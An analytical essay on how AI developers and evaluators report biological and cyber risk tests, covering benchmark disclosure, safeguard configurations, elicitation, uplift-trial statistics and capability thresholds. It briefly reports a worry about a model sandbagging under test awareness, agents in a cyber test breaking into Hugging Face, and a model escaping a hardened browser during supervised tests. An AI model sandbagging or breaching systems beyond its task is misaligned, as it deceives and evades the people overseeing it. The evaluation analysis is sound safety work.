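Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. The reports were among the most detailed of the time and were published before STREAM existed. Two analysts scored most of the tests independently, although only one did the first round for Gemini. All three analysts then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object. All three had helped write STREAM, so they understood the criteria well but had a stake in the standard.

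The o3 report met, at least in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long-form questions about biological risk. By the same count, the best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

For 16 of 23 criteria, Reed and colleagues found at least partial compliance in one or more of the three reports, and for eight of those they found full compliance. No report even partly met the other seven. The omissions they stress most are sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have changed the conclusion, which belongs to the category on interpretation. Other gaps would be easy to fix, since a developer can often copy the number of questions or the experts' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

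The o3 report shows how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which each question had one correct option, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which a model has to identify all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this wasn't concealment, but OpenAI's report included no warning that both models might have reached the ceiling of an easier test.

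Google's only baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro was earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. They disclose that their comparison is also flawed, because the experts had taken a harder format of the virology test than the model did.

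Anthropic's report gave no example from its private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something. Developers have reasons to keep questions secret, since a question may itself be hazardous and a published one can end up in the training data of later models. SecureBio goes further and gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't pinpoint and optimize on specific tasks. But one sample question with the pathogen's name blacked out would reveal little, and STREAM also gives credit if an independent party has seen the sensitive details and vouches for them.

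These were the better-documented companies. Epoch AI looked at the biological risk tests of eight developers and found that methods and results were often very opaque, perhaps to avoid spreading hazardous information.

### What has changed in 2026

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 system card, so the evidence on whether developers have closed these gaps is piecemeal, though some of it is encouraging. Anthropic's September card includes the expert average on the virology test and discloses the effect of updating it. OpenAI now includes the answer format in the name of a test, "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", which appears in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a life sciences research model.

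OpenAI has also started to show which tests it uses to assess the High and Critical biological thresholds. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts them under their own headings, apart from "additional informational assessments". This covers much of what STREAM requires on whether a test is central to the safety assessment. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes details that outsiders need to judge the newer tests. One test measures how well a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. For another, on running a simulated laboratory, OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet have a threshold for concerning uplift.

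Elicitation still looks like the weak point. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted in an August project overview for a working group on biological evaluations that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can affect its score, and that reports don't always give the setting. A 2026 card from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably score higher than its 2025 predecessor, but probably not much higher on elicitation.

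### One model in several configurations

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a finding has to specify which safeguards the tested model had. The variants SecureBio received all came from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model, but had different safeguards. One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and reported preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

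| Configuration | Requests refused on the screening test |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards ("railfree") | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first variant | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | 100%, through system-level blocks |

It is therefore accurate to report that GPT-6.2 Astra refused none, 2.1% or all of the requests. But its ability hardly varied, as four pre-release variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test.

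The 2.1% figure is a strong reason to test models both with and without safeguards. Every variant with production safeguards always refused the task, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed that the model itself rarely refused. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with their classifiers off. SecureBio reported the change, and OpenAI supplied the updated variant. But an evaluator who tested only the first variant would have described a model that the public never got.

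A report also needs to define "refused". In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence in a request with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought this could reduce the direct risk, but it also thought the help might still transfer to harmful inputs. A reader comparing refusal rates needs to know how the evaluator counted such answers.

SecureBio's 61% excludes refused questions, and SecureBio says the score doesn't describe the help available to users under production safeguards. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports a model's refusal rate alongside a similar measure, the severity of the answers the model does give. Without the refusal rate, readers can't distinguish a model that almost never complies from one that almost always does. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 61% of the others right, its user gets correct answers to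 30.5% of the whole test. SecureBio's 61% and 2.1% can't be combined this way because they come from different tests. Leaving out refusals can also inflate a score if the model tends to refuse the hardest questions.

A report that gives a model's refusal rate on harmful requests should also give its refusal rate on harmless ones, since a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that includes 144 harmless biology prompts, which models should always answer, alongside prompts they should refuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block benign requests. According to GovAI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether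 safeguards work, so it is safest to publish both raw rates.

SecureBio describes its expert baselines as medians, whereas Anthropic gives an average of 22.1% for what appears to be the same virology test, which may explain the small difference from 21.6%. The comparison with experts also uses virology, one of the model's better results. The model scored about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra there but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge, so it would be wrong to describe it as more capable in biology overall. On the screening test without safeguards, it scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for its predecessor.

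A report can state the configuration in one sentence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does so in its abstract, explaining that AISI disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results therefore "do not reflect performance where safeguards are engaged", as they are in public deployment.

### How elicitation moves a score

In 2025 Anthropic tested its models on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 and its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR had previously got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The gap between the two organizations' scores for the older model was thus ten times the gap between the two models in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic rightly cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but a reader who wanted to know how good Sonnet 3.7 was at research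 engineering still had no usable figure.

Google DeepMind's case involved the scoring more than the prompting. On its only test of AI research ability, it first reported a score of about 0.15 based on single attempts. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, a model that succeeds at a task 15% of the time has a 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%, chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts.

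A model's single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores can both be correct, and which is more useful depends on whether the user can recognize a success. Someone writing an exploit can run it and see whether it works, while someone following a laboratory protocol may learn only after weeks of work that a step was wrong. Treating one score as the model's capability therefore makes an assumption about whether the user can recognize a success. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting both scores and the number of attempts.

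In the sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, the invented model's average rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with extra scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools). The average reaches 63.7% with a larger computing budget and the best of five answers, just above the experts' 62%. Readers learn far more from a table with those three rows than from a statement that the evaluators used "best-practice elicitation".

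A prompt may suit one model much better than another, so using the same prompt for every model can make a comparison unfair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but allowing the prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who adjust their prompts as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a model scored higher because it is more capable or because the evaluators worked harder on its prompts.

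Since 2025, models' ability to recognize tests has become harder to ignore. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's system card, relays OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Its scores on the tests for the High biological threshold had fallen slightly, and Mowshowitz worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. The small fall may well have a cause other than sandbagging. But STREAM's three elicitation criteria don't cover test awareness, and a report on a current model should state whether evaluators looked for it and what they found.

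### Choosing the words

Past-tense verbs such as "completed", "answered" and "refused" describe what happened in a particular test. "Can" is acceptable after even one success, provided the success rate follows. "Cannot" requires much more evidence, because a failure may be due to the prompt, the tools or the time limit.

Two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from GPT-6.2. According to the model's card, which Turner quotes, their verdict was that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The qualifier "in our tests" is good, but OpenAI had told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, so the verdict is weak evidence of what a specialist could get. A capability finding would include how many prompts the experts tried and how many of the answers they rated as novel.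 OpenAI could probably publish both numbers without revealing any of the ideas.

Verbs that express assurance, such as "make sure," have the same problem. OpenAI wrote that it retests GPT-6 Astra on jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing, "to make sure Astra is robust" against them. The corresponding finding would be how many old jailbreaks OpenAI retried and how many still worked.

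Comparisons should name both sides and give both results. When Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, readers learned which model was ahead but not by how much. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular, has "sharp increase" in its title, which readers can't check without a scale. The text more usefully says that the model found and exploited previously unknown software flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify. The finding would be complete if it included the number of flaws and the budget each model had.

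A report that describes a model as "above expert level" has to describe the experts and the conditions under which they worked. If it calls the model "better than its predecessor", both models have to have been tested on the same version of the test, with the same safeguards and comparable elicitation.

Adjectives and colorful verbs usually carry a judgment about size or importance. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), a news story on AISI's test, has such a verb in its headline, but the summary underneath says that the model solved the range "in all 12 runs, with safeguards off". An evaluator can nearly always replace "impressive", "concerning", "limited" or "modest" with a number. If there is no number, the evaluator probably hasn't measured what the word describes.

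Small words can also add a judgment to a finding. SecureBio wrote that the first variant "only refused 2.1% of requests", and "only" implies that the model should have refused more. Most readers would agree, but the word is unnecessary because the same sentence gives the comparison behind that judgment, that previous pre-release versions had refused 100%.

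## Reporting uplift studies

An uplift study is an experiment in which some participants get the model and others get only the usual resources. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare the results. This is more useful for judging risk than a benchmark score, which describes a model working alone, because the worry is about what someone could do with the model's help. But most of these studies are small, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from the same study.

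### How the studies work

Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random. If people could choose, those keen on AI might pick the model group, and they might also be better at research. With random assignment, the groups start out different only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups get larger.

An uplift study compares the model with whatever the control group uses, which is normally the internet. Keeping AI out of the control group is getting harder. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. Some researchers therefore block AI tools on the devices they give participants.

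The participants stand in for attackers, and their task stands in for part of the work of making a weapon. They might write a plan or carry out a laboratory procedure with harmless materials. The outcome can be a score or whether they finished the task. Experts usually grade written plans against a rubric (a list of what a good answer contains), and they should not know which participants had access to the model.

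Even a perfect uplift study would yield only a capability finding, which is how much better people like the participants did at a particular task with a particular model. It would not show whether attackers want to try, whether they can get materials, how long they persist or whether anyone stops them. Participants also often get a model with its safeguards turned off. Estimating the probability of harm from uplift requires assumptions about all of these factors.

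### Two studies from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organization RAND, compared attack plans by small teams that had a language model and the web with plans by teams that had only the web. The study had 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64, according to a table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap between the two groups at least as large as the observed one 64% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this figure is below 5%.

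RAND summarized its result by saying that the models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". This is a risk judgment, because the study compared plans. The word "measurably" is important because a study with 15 teams could detect only a very large change. One forum post left the qualifier out of its title, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. The post also reports that the RAND researchers want to make future tests more sensitive.

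The other, larger study was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In it, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students each completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. An expert scored the answers without knowing which ones involved the model, and a second expert checked the scores. Access to GPT-4 was associated with an accuracy gain of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 points for the students.

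Neither gain was significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run. Running many tests will produce a few "significant" results by luck, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, the cut-off becomes 0.5%. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

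OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" and that it may help experts get information about biological threats. A second forum post restated this in its title as *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, though its author later added a note about objections to the statistics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had objected that OpenAI had "in no way proven that there is not an important positive relationship". Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reported that the critics' main complaint was OpenAI's statistical correction.

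The critics have a good point, although the Bonferroni correction is standard. It reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. OpenAI wanted a tripwire, and it acknowledged that for a tripwire, a missed danger could be far worse than a false alarm. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by naming total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, which would have needed no correction.

The study also doesn't show that experts gain more than students, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'.

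### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

*Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) credited only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. OpenAI's earlier study evidently did not count. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
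|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic doesn't define the ± where it reports these scores. If it is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals varied, then with nine people per group the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If it is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, the interval is about 0.8 to 7.5, and the trial doesn't establish that the model helped.

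Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was lower, but Anthropic judged it close enough to 2.8 that the company was "unable to rule out ASL-3", the safety level at which its policy then required stronger safeguards. That judgment was reasonable, since both intervals include 2.8. Anthropic also worded its conclusion carefully, describing the limits of the evidence.

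Anthropic's wording later became less careful. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), the company wrote that its trials showed models giving "clearer warning signs of contributing to biorisk". It reported fewer critical failures in participants' plans with Claude, but didn't mention that every plan had contained some. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examines whether Anthropic's tests as a whole supported its decision.

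### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Participants received only safety training and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

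The preregistered main outcome was completing three tasks that model the production of a virus. All the materials were harmless.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 | 5 of 76 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 | 40 of 64 | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |
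| A "typical" task, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Almost no participants finished, so the trial provided little evidence about its main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that, at the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

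The one significant difference in success rates appears only among regular attenders. That analysis excludes 25 people, and the reasons for missing sessions may have differed between the groups, so it loses some of the protection of random assignment. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each task to involve a separate skill. With the type of correction OpenAI used, applied to only four tests, the significance cut-off would have been 1.25%, and this result, with a p-value of 2.5%, would not have been significant.

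Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues concluded that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" but brought a modest benefit. This fits the data if "did not" describes only what happened in the trial. They went further in proposing that their pooled estimate could ground policy debates because it excludes average effects above 2.6-fold. That estimate comes from an analysis they added after completion rates proved so low, and they warn elsewhere that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a biological safety benchmark, cites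 the trial as finding no significant overall uplift and includes the important qualification that high failure rates in both groups reduced the study's power.

### Novices at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with or without access to several AI models. On the virology test that developers use for their models, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those without scored 5.1%. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, averaged 22.2%.

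Zhang and colleagues' abstract reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices with AI were right about 3.4 times as often. The gap between the two measures widens as success becomes more common. A rise from 50% to 80% gives an odds ratio of 4, although people succeed only 1.6 times as often. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* repeats the figure as a "4.16× accuracy uplift".

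The number of participants also needs explaining. Ten people without a science background answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 did the programming tasks, typically one each. Alternating is a good way to cancel out differences in ability, but most of the benchmarks still measure how much AI helped the same ten people.

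AI didn't help on one long virology task, where the AI group scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%. Everyone had received the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed the need to search for it. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding sources quickly, which is useful to an attacker but less so to one who already has the right paper.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI may be "materially lowering one of the most important historical barriers" to developing biological weapons. They called on governments and developers either to demonstrate that deployed models don't make dangerous biology much easier or to add substantially stronger safeguards. The conclusion is hedged with "may" and is defensible, though the study included no laboratory work. The recommendation depends on a view about who should bear the burden of proof, which accuracy scores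 can't settle.

The paper's abstract overstates its finding about safeguards by treating participants who didn't mention difficulty as having reported little of it. In the body, 89.6% of participants with AI "provided no indication of difficulty" in getting past safeguards, but the abstract describes the same 89.6% as having "reported little difficulty".

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both novice studies, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and hands-on skill as a significant remaining barrier. That is a fair reading, but the studies differed in participants and outcomes as well as setting, so they can't show that the laboratory alone explains the gap.

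### Claude Mythos Preview and after

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise. In one, participants had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the 10 using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. An earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, but could spread the 16 hours over four days instead of three. The older model's better result suggests that luck or test conditions could account for a difference of one failure.

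Anthropic also reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview were "significantly better" than those written by six people with only the internet. The text doesn't give the number of failures in the control group. An outside summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives that group's average score as 0.27 of the available points, compared with 0.68 for the model working without a human.

The model clearly improved participants' scores, but nobody wrote a protocol that could work, so uplift on that measure was zero. With only 12 people, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%. Anthropic had set its benchmark for notable capability at fewer than 1.8 failures on average, and the group missed it by a wide margin. Anthropic still treated the model as likely to have crossed the CB-1 threshold for known weapons because other tests, including ratings by expert testers,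 had met their benchmarks.

In the second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found that no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, and Anthropic concluded that the model "does not yet distinguish workable approaches from unworkable ones" well enough to replace expertise. The card calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group. Graders instead judged how much the model had contributed.

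The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial whose result does not support the conclusion drawn from it. Beam's developer recruited 20 participants to test whether the model would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, would. The difference was not significant, and one outlier had a large influence. The developer wrote that, given the small sample and the outlier, it could only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

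This is a strong claim about both models, but the small sample and the outlier justify only weak conclusions. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but not whether either helps more than the internet. The developer would need a group with neither model to test that, because the comparison could look the same whether both models helped a great deal or not at all. The result shows only that the trial did not establish a difference between Beam and Kimi K3.

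### One result, several sentences

The main result of the laboratory trial was that 4 of the 77 people with AI finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

- The difference is 5.2 − 6.6 = −1.4 percentage points.
- The ratio is 5.2 ÷ 6.6 = 0.79.
- For a 95% interval, take the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.236. Its standard error is √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.651. The interval is −0.236 ± 1.96 × 0.651, or −1.51 to 1.04, which converts back to ratios of 0.22 and 2.83.

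Hong and colleagues' more exact method gives an interval of 0.24 to 2.62. That is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

| Sentence | Basis | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "No significant uplift" | The interval includes 1, which means no effect | The models are safe |
| "Cannot exclude a large effect" | The interval extends to 2.62 | The models may be dangerous |
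| "2.5 times better" | Plan scores with Claude Opus 4, 63% against 25% | The models are dangerous |

The first two sentences are both true of the same nine people who finished. The third comes from the planning trial. The laboratory trial doesn't support it, but doesn't contradict it either, because 2.5 is inside the interval. A score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean an attack is 2.5 times as likely to work, since a plan can earn most of the points and still contain a mistake that would make the attack fail.

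All three kinds of sentence can fit the same pair of numbers. In the same trial, 18.2% of the AI group and 9.2% of the internet group reached an intermediate milestone in measuring RNA, a ratio of 1.97 with an interval of 0.87 to 4.55. A writer could accurately say that AI nearly doubled the success rate, that it had no significant effect, or that the data can't exclude a fourfold effect. A writer who picked this milestone from among all the outcomes because it looked alarming would mislead readers, even if they reported the interval.

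A report should give both the ratio and the difference, because they leave different impressions. For the main outcome, the upper end of the interval is 2.62 as a ratio and 6.9 percentage points as a difference. "Up to 2.6 times as many" sounds worse than "up to 7 more in every 100".

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to uplift studies is that their samples are too small. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the customary 80% probability would take roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as in the laboratory trial. Larger studies cost more. They also teach more people about biological threats, which OpenAI gave as a reason for keeping its study small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos, argues that such studies can't rely on traditional statistical significance and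 should combine numbers with observations of how people worked. That seems right, though it gives researchers more freedom to reach the verdict they expected. They can limit this by deciding in advance which observations would count as evidence.

Expert panels can be even smaller. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 card* agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that the judgment may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

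Another objection is that students and contractors are poor stand-ins for terrorists. Studies that use them could underestimate or overestimate the uplift to a real attacker. A determined attacker might persist for years, while OpenAI's participants had five hours. But the novices in the laboratory trial were paid and had a fully equipped laboratory. Participants' skill with AI also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who had the models' help, so a user who knew when to trust the models might have done better. No recruitment method fully solves this, but evaluators can describe the participants in the report and state which attackers they resemble.

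Critics also object that most trials grade plans rather than laboratory work. Anthropic agrees that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world. How much weaker depends on how hard the hands-on work is. In a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people and fairly basic procedures, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many think. The larger trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, more than the researchers had expected, but nearly everyone failed at the later steps.

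Planning trials are still worth running. They are quicker and safer than laboratory work, and a fatal error in a plan shows what the participant and the model together failed to get right.

Models also improve faster than researchers can publish. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic made a similar point about the RAND study, whose experiments took place in 2023. A finding of no uplift weakens with age much more than a finding of uplift, because a later model is likely to help at least as much as an earlier one. The control group's results stay useful longest. A finding that few people can do a task with the internet alone still helps in judging later models, as long as the internet doesn't change much.

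The thresholds are the hardest part to defend. For the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic associated a ratio of 5 or more with significant additional risk, but it didn't show how it derived that number, or the lower limit of 2.8, from its threat analysis. A ratio of 5 was impossible because the control group scored 25%, and a perfect score would have been four times that. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the gain in score, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain was 0.75.

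Whether a model crosses a threshold set as a ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. With a ratio of 2.8, a control score of 10% puts the threshold at a plan that scores 28%, which is probably useless, while a control score of 25% puts it at 70%. A more generous rubric or a better-educated control group could therefore move a model across the threshold without any change in the model.

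The other cut-offs have similar problems. Anthropic explained its limit of 1.8 critical failures by noting that the virus protocol was already published, which justifies a strict limit but not that particular number. OpenAI set its level of concern at a score of 8 out of 10, which Marcus called arbitrary. OpenAI's reply is the best available. It conceded that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and it reported results for other cut-offs. An arbitrary cut-off does little harm when readers can see that another would have given the same answer, and here there was no significant difference at either 7 or 8.

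### Wording the result

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. "Uplift" has several meanings, and in safety research it often suggests danger.

Without calling the models safe or dangerous, a report could describe the laboratory trial this way: "Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 4 of 77 novices with AI models and the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with the internet alone (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62)." The report should add that the researchers chose this outcome in advance and that the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

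A report that gives a multiplier needs to specify whether it compares scores, success rates or odds, and to include the two numbers behind it. "No evidence of uplift" is acceptable for an inconclusive trial if the interval follows immediately. "Evidence of no material uplift" requires a threshold for "material" and an interval entirely below it. If a developer had defined material uplift in advance as a doubling of the success rate, the laboratory trial would not have supported that claim, because its interval extends to 2.62.

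## Setting thresholds and saying what would cross them

A capability threshold determines what a company has to do about a test result. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the High level needs stronger safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that lists the company's planned protections for each threshold. Because reaching a threshold triggers spending and delay, it matters whether its definition describes something a tester can observe.

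| Threshold | Words about ability | Words about harm or the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful assistance" in creating a threat | The threat is "known" and "severe" |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | The threat is "highly dangerous" |
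| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Without human help, finds unknown flaws of every severity and builds working exploits, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The targets are "hardened" and, for exploits, also "many", "real-world" and "critical" |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
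| Anthropic CB-2 | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | That expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons, which could cause catastrophic harm |
| Google DeepMind, first critical capability level for weapons of mass destruction | Gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources in reference scenarios | The uplift adds expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber comes closest to a pure statement of ability. An outside lab could test for it once everyone agreed how much protection makes a target "hardened" and how many targets count as "many". Google DeepMind's level, from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, is the furthest from a statement of ability because it depends on added expected harm, which nobody can measure by running a model. A finding that a model has reached this level is therefore already a risk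 judgment. The company partly makes up for this with alert thresholds, test results below the critical level that prompt a closer look.

Anthropic defines some of the vaguer terms in CB-2 in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. The "small number" of specialists it would otherwise need to recruit from is something like hundreds, and the harm has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The most useful footnote sets the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without it, a new model could fall below the threshold because a competitor already offered the same help. But the definition still depends on expertise being the main barrier to novel weapons. If the main barrier is materials or testing, a model could replace every specialist and add little danger.

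### The Astra decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement included the definition of Critical but no scores and no estimate of how likely Astra was to meet that definition. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High or lower.

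The company acted at once. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, and it began monitoring every agentic use of the model, including in training and evaluation. It also promised to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model. (A separate two-week pause in some training had followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents running a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Astra had no part in that.)

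OpenAI published the first evidence on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it wrote that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-supervised tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full privileges on a hardened operating system.

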